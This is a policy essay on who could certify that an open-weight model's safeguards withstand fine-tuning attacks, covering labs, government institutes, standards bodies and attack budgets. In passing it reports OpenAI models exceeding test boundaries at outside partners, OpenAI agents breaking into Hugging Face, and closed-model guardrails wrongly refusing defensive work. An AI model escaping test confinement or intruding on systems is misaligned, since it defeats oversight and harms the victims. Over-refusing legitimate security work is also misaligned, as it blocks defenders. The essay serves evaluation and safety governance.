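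For an open-weight release, the safeguards and the dangerous capabilities matter most. OpenAI wants assessors with grey-box access to test whether safeguards survive jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer despite its training) and whether they stop the model from giving meaningful help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But a jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so grey-box access would be enough for an open-weight model only if it let assessors retrain the model.

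Other parts of OpenAI's plan assume that the company keeps control of the model. The plan calls for assessors to examine how AI agents interact with access controls and sandboxes, the closed environments that confine them. But anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model can decide whether to use either.

The document also sets out seven principles for how assessors should work, covering agreed questions, access in proportion to the task, transparent methods, the assessors' competence and independence, and responsible publication. Companies would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes its findings. OpenAI can fix a closed model while customers are using it, but an open-weight developer has to make the fix before anyone downloads the weights. The waiting period would therefore have to delay the release as well as the report. Otherwise a developer could publish the weights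 during that period, and the public would learn of the flaw after copies had spread.

Companies may also request redactions. Some make sense for fine-tuning tests, since a full description of a successful attack could help an attacker, but readers cannot judge the certificate without knowing the attack budget and the score. thezvi quotes Apollo's later agreement, under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A contract for a fine-tuning test could use the same rule and also prohibit redacting the budget and score.

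### Who has to hire an outsider

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits. In July 2026 it adopted SB 315, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). According to a fact sheet from the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

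The auditor checks whether the company complied with its own safety framework. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must address topics including catastrophic risks, measures against them and third-party evaluations. The auditor can check that a company ran adversarial fine-tuning tests if its framework promises them, but a company that promises only to measure refusals may pass the audit without anyone having fine-tuned the model.

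The law may also miss some open-weight models altogether. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A rough estimate for gpt-oss-120b multiplies its 2.1 million processor hours by 3,600 seconds and by 10^15 operations a second, about the most that an H100 can do in standard 16-bit arithmetic:

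2,100,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24

That is less than a tenth of the threshold. OpenAI falls under the law because of its larger models, but on this estimate its best-known open-weight model would not count as a frontier model. A start-up below the revenue limit would not need an auditor, however capable its model.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to asking for a fine-tuning test. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, and the Code gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. They also commit to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model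 that has already gone through the Code's process, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator early on and found none.

The AI Act exempts open models from some of its duties, but not from those for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. By the estimate above, gpt-oss-120b would probably fall just short of that threshold too, although the European Commission can add models below it to the category. An evaluator could run the kind of test a certificate needs on models in the category, but the Code doesn't set an attack budget or a passing score.

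President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. All of these companies except Anthropic have published open-weight models. The accord also provides for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model has no monitoring or detection on the computers of people who download it. An auditor could read "controls" broadly enough to include safeguards in the weights, but the clause does not require a fine-tuning test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law, sets no single testing method and does not create a common government-appointed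 auditor.

### Findings that nobody answers for

Critics can object that private evaluators sell findings without having to answer for them, as a certifier must. If an evaluator reports that a model withstood its attacks and a better attack succeeds a month later, the evaluator may lose some reputation but has usually broken no duty to the public, because its contract is with the developer. Trust in contractors also depends on whether they can keep a dangerous model contained. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners.

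Supporters of private auditing can reply that accountants did not start out with public duties either. In the United States, the Securities Act of 1933 made accountants liable to investors for misstatements in the accounts they had certified for new securities. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can bar them from such audits by revoking their registration. It also writes auditing standards, which the government's securities regulator must approve before they take effect.

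Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit whose standards would need final government approval. It could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation, so an evaluator that certified a model after a careless fine-tuning test could lose the right to certify others.

The history only partly supports the reply. Enron's large and well-known auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been under legal duties for decades, so duties without inspections were evidently not enough. But accountants also had detailed rules to check a company's books against. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing AI companies requires meaningful safety standards too, and fine-tuning has no agreed list of attacks or passing score. Until it does, an inspector could establish that an evaluator ran the attacks it had promised, but would have no standard for judging whether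 it should have promised more.

An inspector of fine-tuning certificates could download the certified weights and attack them with its own methods. This would make its job easier in one respect than that of the PCAOB, which needs the auditor's working papers to check an audit of company accounts.

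## A government AI institute certifies it

Unlike a private evaluator, a government AI institute takes no fee from the developer and has no contract to lose, and lawmakers can question its director about a bad decision.

A government AI institute's greatest advantage is access to classified information. To judge whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and governments classify much of that knowledge. Staff with security clearances could check a fine-tuned model's answers against what the state knows about weapons programmes. They could also fine-tune the model on classified material to imitate an attacker who works for a hostile government.

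According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, an order that President Trump signed in June 2026 makes the US Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies responsible for classified benchmarks that identify models with advanced hacking abilities. Evaluators without security clearance could not run these benchmarks.

Secrecy also makes a certificate harder to check. If an institute certified a model against a classified passing score, readers would know as little about that score as they do about OpenAI's for gpt-oss, although the institute, unlike OpenAI, would have nothing to sell. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who accepts that there may be good reasons to classify a benchmark but sees none to hide how the testing programme works. An institute could likewise keep its weapons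 questions secret but publish the attack budget and the rule for passing.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, and it does not approve models. When the British government founded the institute in 2023, it stated that the institute's evaluations would not designate any system as safe and that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions.

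The British institute has far more money than its American counterpart. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The British institute says it has more than 100 technical staff.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute also know a lot about fine-tuning attacks, because they helped to develop one of the most promising defences. They worked with the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI to train models on filtered data. The institute reports that such filtering can resist adversarial fine-tuning more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training, without significantly reducing performance. Stephen Casper, a co-author at the institute, says in the University of Oxford's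 *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous tasks* (2025) that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts.

This expertise would create a conflict of interest if the institute certified a model trained on filtered data, because it would be judging a method its own staff developed. Defences tend to last longer in their inventors' tests than in other people's, so it would be better for an independent team to choose the attacks.

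UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the tests covered individual hacking tasks and simulated networks, and the institute warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

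The study bears on the capability claim, not on whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. Both models were already available to download, so a bad result could not have prevented their release. But the gap between closed and open-weight models gives an institute some warning. The British testers examined OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra before its public release. If the gap stays about the same, they can expect open-weight models with similar hacking skills in roughly half a year, and could use that time to decide what score should rule out a certificate.

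### The American centre

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, cannot demand access to models or block their release. The June order invites companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. It states that nothing in the programme is mandatory or part of a federal licensing regime. An American institute would therefore need a different legal basis to issue binding approvals.

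CAISI's best-known work on open weights concerns Chinese models. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* asked it to examine Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. CAISI went further, reporting in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

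CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier also differs from the British estimate of four to seven months. Both may be right, since CAISI measured general capabilities and the British institute measured only hacking. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general gap of four to eight months, based on external data. Still, if a certificate required a model to trail the best closed models by, say, eight months, DeepSeek V4 Pro might pass on CAISI's figure but would fail on the British hacking estimate.

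The two institutes together evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3. One test measured how far a model got towards exploiting each of 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading American models but set a new high for open-weight ones. Its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Fine-tuning K3 to stop refusing such requests would be pointless, so a certifier could only judge whether its hacking skills were dangerous.

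CAISI would struggle to certify every open-weight release. A moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so CAISI's whole allocation would pay for at most ten a year, while RAND's count of open-weight families works out to about 28 a year.

The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is also poorly placed to act as an independent judge. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its director had lost the job in April within days of being hired, and the successor resigned a few months later. According to two former officials, the administration recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute unwelcome findings to please the technology industry, while others hope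 the connection will bring the centre more influence and money. An institute that takes no fee from developers can still depend on a government that wants a particular answer.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Office can demand documents from a provider. It can also evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to determine whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including source code. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

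These powers suit an investigator better than a certifier. Providers do not need the Office's approval before they release a model, but the Office can check whether they evaluated it properly. Once a developer has published the weights, the Office can download them like anyone else, so its right of access matters mainly for unpublished material, such as training data or records of the developer's own fine-tuning tests. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but this would not remove copies users already have.

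In 2025, the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. The Office also has many other duties under the Act. It is unclear whether the Office has used its new powers to order a fine-tuning test.

### The American exemption for open weights

On 4 August 2026, US officials showed AI companies the framework for the voluntary tests created by the June order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Various officials carry out the reviews, rather than a single agency. The White House did not publish the framework.

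News organizations described the exemption differently. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests* reported that it applied to open-weight models in general and named Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama as examples of open models. Ramkumar (2026), in The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, wrote that it applied to open models made by US companies. Bloomberg's report, which The Straits Times published as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, focused on Chinese models.

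The definition Axios reported would explain all three accounts. If the framework covers only closed models, every open-weight model falls outside it, wherever its developer is based. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also cites three people who said the policy would not apply to open-weight models, and it mentions no limit by country.

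American companies had a reason to volunteer for the review, since executives told The Wall Street Journal that bypassing it would be risky if safety concerns came up later. Chinese companies had much less reason. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy: "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The exemption therefore mostly deprives the government of early access to American open-weight models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

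Inclusion alone would not have produced a certificate, because the programme is about hacking and has no known fine-tuning test. But it would have given government testers the weights for up to 30 days before release, which is probably long enough for a limited test. The framework also requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who opens a model, both of which testers would need for copies they had deliberately made dangerous.

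The exemption may not last. Officials told companies at the same August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell. On 13 August PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing the magazine Wired, described a plan to include them once they match frontier models' capabilities. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Jay Clayton, who chairs the new Super Intelligence Force at the White House, warned that people can use released open models for "nefarious" purposes, as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports.

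As of early December 2026, the government is not known to have announced an end to the exemption. The safest assumption is that it still applies, but officials could have changed an unpublished framework without telling the public.

### The dispute over mandatory review

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 public letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

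The signatories acknowledged that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks", CBS News reports. They argued that open models also let more people find and repair vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. An incident from the same month supports their argument. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the guardrails of closed models had misclassified its work as an attack. A few days after the letter, Amodei disputed a different part of the case, that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He wrote that the opposite was "at least as likely".

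Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which compete with free ones, and Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models.

Their positions are also partly compatible, since a company could sign the letter and still accept a compulsory test. They conflict when a model fails and the reviewer can block its release, which amounts to prohibiting that model. How often models would fail depends on the requirement. Hardly any capable open-weight model published so far would pass if its refusals had to survive a serious fine-tuning attack. If a model only had to be harmless without its refusals, gpt-oss would pass on OpenAI's evidence. Someone who supports mandatory review of the capability claim could therefore reasonably oppose mandatory review of durability.

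The Trump administration opposes mandatory requirements. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in August that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth" and be obsolete within 48 hours of going through the process. Obsolescence is a fair worry for a fixed list of fine-tuning attacks, since new methods could make it out of date, but a less convincing objection to a rule that testers must use the strongest attacks known at the time.

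Five Democratic senators asked Trump on 4 August to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They also warned, in the letter quoted by Reuters, against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems while Chinese ones look cheaper and more predictable. Their proposal would leave Chinese developers free to publish untested models, so the government would have to control the use of those models instead. One option is a rule the administration considered in 2025, which would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches.

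The lobbying has continued. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance was asking lawmakers to protect access to open-weight models, partly because they lower the cost of AI.

### Whether an institute could refuse a certificate

An institute that depends on voluntary access may hesitate to fail a model, because the developer could withhold the next one. The British institute learned how easily it can lose access in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time the institute had no part in pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* covered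 reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. The White House had reportedly asked both to withhold their models until an American review was complete.

The administration then changed its mind, according to a Telegraph story that The Straits Times cited on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

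Nothing public suggests that the institute lost access because of an unfavourable finding. Anthropic's reasons are unknown, and the later request came from a foreign government. The episode does show that a certificate scheme built on voluntary access could stop working for reasons unrelated to the tests.

Supporters of the institutes can reply that open-weight developers have less power to retaliate. A company can keep a closed model away from testers indefinitely, but once it publishes the weights of an open one, the institute can download them, attack them and announce that the safeguards failed. A developer that cares about its reputation would probably prefer to hear this in private first. But other developers might not care, and a failing result after publication comes too late to prevent the release. Only a legal duty to submit the model before release would be enough for these developers,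 and none of the three institutes can rely on one.

### The state's name on a product

A developer could advertise a certificate as if the government had recommended its model. Because the weights are open, strangers could make the same claim about copies they had altered. If someone later used a certified model in an attack, the public would blame the government, whether or not the victims could sue it. Certificates could also look like trade policy. The administration wants America to lead in AI, so if CAISI certified an American model and failed a Chinese one, many people would suspect favouritism even if both had faced the same attacks in testing.

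An AI institute could follow the example of car safety testing. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards, according to the Associated Press. A buyer can use a crash result without believing that the government recommends the car. An AI institute could likewise publish the exact model file, the attacks, the budget and the highest score after fine-tuning, without calling the model "safe".

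This would avoid most of the appearance of endorsement, but it would produce a test report rather than a certificate. To issue a certificate, the institute would also have to set a passing score and defend it. Another weakness of the comparison with cars is that attackers keep looking for new ways to remove safeguards, so a model's good result becomes outdated much faster than a car's crash-test result.

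### From researcher to regulator

Developers tell the institutes about weaknesses partly because the institutes help fix them. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration in which its specialists identify vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. A company might be less open about an unfinished defence with an official who could delay its product. An institute that issued approvals would also have to deal with appeals and lobbying, which would leave its researchers less time to find better attacks.

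One remedy is for the institute only to report a score, and for a regulator or a law to determine what follows from it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested one possible deciding body, an independent agency modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. The agency would give AI companies a significant say over safety reviews. Another proposal, by Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan in a New York Times article quoted in The Week's *AI*, would have independent expert bodies conduct mandatory audits of developers' safety claims under government oversight.

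Separating testing from certification would work less well for fine-tuning than for most tests, because the choice of attack budget largely determines the result. Suppose a safeguard first fails at 3,000 training steps. The institute in effect passes the model if it stops at 2,000 steps and fails it if it continues to 5,000, even if another body signs the decision. To remain a researcher rather than a certifier, the institute would need someone else to set the attacks and the budget before it saw the model.

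## Standards bodies and accredited laboratories certify it

In many industries, people who never see the particular product choose the attacks, loads or temperatures used to test it. These manufacturers, researchers, users and officials meet in a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), to agree on a requirement and publish it for all products of a type.

Standards bodies write requirements but usually don't certify that anyone meets them. When a product or company is called "ISO certified", a certification company has inspected it using ISO's standards; ISO itself does no inspections. BSI, Britain's national standards body, is an exception, because it also sells certification through a separate part of its business. Certifying open-weight models through standards would require a chain of five roles, usually filled by different organizations.

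### From a written requirement to a certificate

Suppose a standard turned the earlier example of a safety claim into a requirement that a model score at most 0.30 after fine-tuning with any of six listed methods, for up to 5,000 steps on up to 10,000 examples. A developer wants one open-weight model certified before release.

A standards committee sets the methods, the budget and the passing score without knowing about the particular model a laboratory will later test, and it cannot relax them for that model's developer. If the requirement proves too weak, the committee revises it for everyone.

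The scheme owner, which might be a government department or an industry association, turns the standard into a working programme. It decides which laboratories and certifiers may take part, how long before release the developer must hand over the weights, how long a certificate lasts, and when a newly discovered attack requires a retest. It would deal with this model only if someone disputed the result or later broke the safeguards.

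The testing laboratory attacks the model. It works under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories, which requires competent staff, impartiality and validated methods. It records a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, measures the model's baseline, runs all six attacks and reports the highest score, say 0.27, along with the budget it used. The laboratory may state that 0.27 is below 0.30, but it does not issue the certificate.

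The certification body works under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organizations that certify products. Its staff check that the laboratory tested the right file, tried every method and used the full budget. Someone who took no part in the testing then decides whether to issue the certificate. The certification body can suspend or withdraw it later.

Under ISO/IEC 17011, the accreditation body assesses the laboratory and the certification body, not the model. It sends assessors to watch their staff at work and judge their competence. It accredits them only for defined tasks, so a laboratory accredited to test website security could not use that accreditation to vouch for its fine-tuning attacks.

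Of the five organizations, only the laboratory attacks the model. If its attacks are weak, the others will process a misleading score correctly.

### What the chain would add

Under a published standard, developers and the public would know the passing score in advance. The developer could not choose that score, and any reader could compare the laboratory's result with it. By contrast, OpenAI judged gpt-oss against thresholds that it has never disclosed, and METR could only ask for them.

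Separating the roles also makes favouritism harder. A laboratory that wanted to please a customer could not raise the passing score or shorten the list of attacks. It could still run the attacks halfheartedly, but someone could ask a second laboratory to repeat the test on the same file, and the developer could not be sure that laboratory would be as lenient.

A developer that disagreed with being refused certification could appeal. ISO/IEC 17065 requires certification bodies to handle appeals, and the people who decide an appeal must not have worked on the original case. Appeals should be easier to settle here than in many other fields, because a laboratory that has broken the safeguards can keep the retrained model, and another laboratory can test it with the same questions.

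Private laboratories could also share the work. RAND's count works out to about 28 new open-weight families a year. That would strain one small government institute, but seven laboratories, for example, could handle four each.

If laboratories compete, though, a model developer could look for the one that is worst at breaking safeguards. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, who compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Accreditation protects against such shopping only if the accreditor can tell a weak laboratory from a strong one.

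### Standards in late 2026

None of the main AI standards and frameworks contains a requirement that a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known AI standard that a company can be certified against. It covers the company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks for its AI work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems. An auditor might check that the developer had assessed the risks of publishing weights and had put somebody in charge of managing them, but would not fine-tune the model. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate and publish a model that stops refusing harmful requests after an hour of fine-tuning.

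The European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. In 2023 the European Commission asked them to cover ten subjects, including robustness and cybersecurity, by April 2025, and they missed that deadline. The request concerned "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter them, for instance by inserting bad examples into the training data. This requirement is about protecting a company's system from intruders, but someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model is changing their own copy.

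The Act requires independent certifiers, called notified bodies, to check some high-risk systems before they go on sale, but it leaves providers to evaluate their own general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, which is used until a European standard is available, sets no passing score for fine-tuning attacks, and as of early December 2026 no European standard is known to set one either.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing centre, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance on how organizations should manage risk, and it contains no pass-or-fail criteria that a laboratory could apply to a model's weights.

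NIST runs a complete certification chain for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt government data. It publishes the security requirements, accredits the private laboratories that test the modules, and decides with its Canadian partner whether to validate them. The programme shows that a government agency can oversee security tests without doing them all itself. However, vendors have often had to wait more than a year for a decision, and an open-weight model held back that long would be outdated when it was published.

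### California's registry of AI auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they make California the first American state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, but neither law requires developers to get an audit.

AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The law gave the state until then to open the registry, but the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought the opening forward to 1 December 2027.

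A fine-tuning test would probably not count as a covered audit. The law's text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines one as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor might therefore check whether a developer had followed its published safety framework, since California requires large frontier developers to do so. But a laboratory that only fine-tuned a model to test its safeguards and reported a score might not have to register.

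Registration is also much weaker than accreditation. Applicants must list any accreditations they hold, but they don't need any. They submit a description of their services and a standard operating procedure, which names the standards they use and explains why they consider their methods reliable. The law requires an audit team to have the skills for the job but does not require the state to test those skills before registration. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry, and it must display a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

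Auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". None are available for tamper resistance, so the clause currently requires nothing there. The law also exempts licensed accountants from its own independence and competence rules if they follow their profession's rules. The profession's rules require accountants to be competent at the work they take on, but an accounting licence is no evidence that someone can fine-tune a model.

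The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft for related reasons. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told lawmakers that the bill was "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging auditors. She predicted that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of inconsistent quality and "breed distrust". The Chamber speaks for businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its criticism applies to fine-tuning tests even under the final law, because a registered auditor could run one weak attack without violating any recognized standard for such tests.

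AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. This rule would be worth copying into a durability scheme, where a laboratory's fine-tuning report would have to name the attacks it had planned but not run.

SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. It creates a voluntary class of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria. Mondaq notes that the state must let companies reuse earlier audits, potentially including ISO/IEC 42001 audits, where the requirements are substantially similar. A company would first need an analysis of the gaps between the two sets of requirements. If California required safeguards to survive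 fine-tuning, that analysis should show that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit contains no evidence on whether they do.

California may adopt a stricter system. In November 2026 the state published recommendations developed with four outside experts. Under these, the state would set baseline standards and require independent tests throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also license the verification organizations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts.

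The plan would give the licensed organizations a larger role than a laboratory has in the ISO chain. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would turn the state's standards into testing procedures as well as assess the models. If the state required only that safeguards "withstand reasonable tampering", one organization might test with 500 training steps and another with 50,000, and developers would prefer the first.

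The experts also want California to consider choosing which auditor does each evaluation. Developers could then no longer pick a lenient auditor, but whether a model passed would still depend on which auditor it got. To prevent this, the state would have to write the attack budget into the standard.

### How a laboratory could show its competence

An accreditor learns more about a laboratory by checking whether its staff can break safeguards that other people have already broken than by reading its procedures and interviewing its staff. ISO/IEC 17025 calls for laboratories to compare their results with those of others where possible. They can do this through a proficiency test, in which an organizer sends the same samples to several laboratories and scores their answers. Water laboratories, for example, receive bottles of water with a known amount of lead added.

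For fine-tuning, the organizer could send the laboratories ten models: five whose safeguards its own specialists broke within the budget, and five whose safeguards they failed to break. Each laboratory would attack all ten without knowing which are which, then return the retrained copies. Its score would be how many of the five breakable models it broke.

A laboratory could not improve its score by claiming to have broken every model, because the organizer can test the copies it returns. If a laboratory broke one of the five models that the organizer's specialists had failed to break, that would be a new finding, and the organizer would count that model as breakable in the next round.

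The organizer may have trouble finding five models whose safeguards survive attack. *TamperBench* broke the refusals of all 21 models it attacked, including five with added defences, while largely preserving their general abilities. The organizer could use models trained on filtered data, or set a smaller attack budget.

Even a perfect score in such a test proves little. Imagine a laboratory that misses 20% of breakable safeguards and so has a 0.8 chance of breaking any one of them. If its results on the five models are independent, the chance that it breaks all five is

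0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

A laboratory that would pass one in five breakable models in real work would still get a perfect score about one time in three.

A larger test distinguishes between the laboratories much better. The table compares a perfect score on five breakable models with a passing score of 45 out of 50.

| Share of breakable safeguards the laboratory breaks | Chance of breaking 5 out of 5 | Chance of breaking at least 45 out of 50 |
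|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 96% |
| 90% | 59% | 62% |
| 80% | 33% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% | practically zero |

With five models, the rule also has almost a one-in-four chance of failing a laboratory that breaks 95% of the safeguards. With fifty, that laboratory nearly always passes, and the one that misses a fifth of the safeguards nearly always fails.

But testing fifty breakable models would take 18,000 runs at the rate used in TamperBench, which tried 40 settings for each of nine attacks, or 360 runs per model. Including an equal number of models whose safeguards hold would double the total. The organizer could instead combine results from ten small rounds, but if it held one every three months, an accreditor would wait two and a half years for a reliable answer, and the laboratory's best people might have left by then.

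The calculation also assumes that each model is an independent test. If all five safeguards used the same defence, a laboratory that knew its weakness would break them all, and its perfect score would show little more than a single success would. The organizer therefore needs varied defences with no published attacks that a laboratory could look up. Each round would need new models, because the laboratories would learn from the old ones.

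A laboratory may also try harder when it knows that an accreditor is watching. Some forensic laboratories address this by mixing test samples into ordinary casework. An organizer could similarly have a cooperating developer pose as a normal customer and submit a model with a known weakness. Such blind tests would show how well the laboratory normally works, but each would cost as much as a full evaluation.

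### Slow committees and fast attackers

An ISO standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication, while researchers publish new ways to remove safeguards every few months. A committee that started now might publish its list of six attacks after attackers had stopped using most of them. Brundage and colleagues, who favour outside audits, consider keeping audit standards from lagging behind the industry one of the most urgent challenges.

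A committee could reduce this problem by listing the attacks separately from the standard. The standard would contain the parts that change slowly, such as how to state a budget, how thoroughly to search for good attack settings and what to report. The scheme owner would keep the list of attacks and update it several times a year. Each certificate would name the version the laboratory used.

The smart-card industry already works roughly this way. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, laboratories try to extract secrets from the chips in bank cards and passports. They rate each attack by the time, expertise, equipment, access and inside knowledge it takes, a measure much like an attack budget. A European group of chip makers, laboratories and certifiers maintains a shared catalogue of attack methods, so it can add a new attack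 without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

This is good evidence that a certification chain can keep up with attackers who learn. Banks and governments buy smart-card chips in large numbers and insist on certificates, so chip makers have to pay for the tests. But most people who download an open-weight model pay nothing for it and have no such leverage over its developer.

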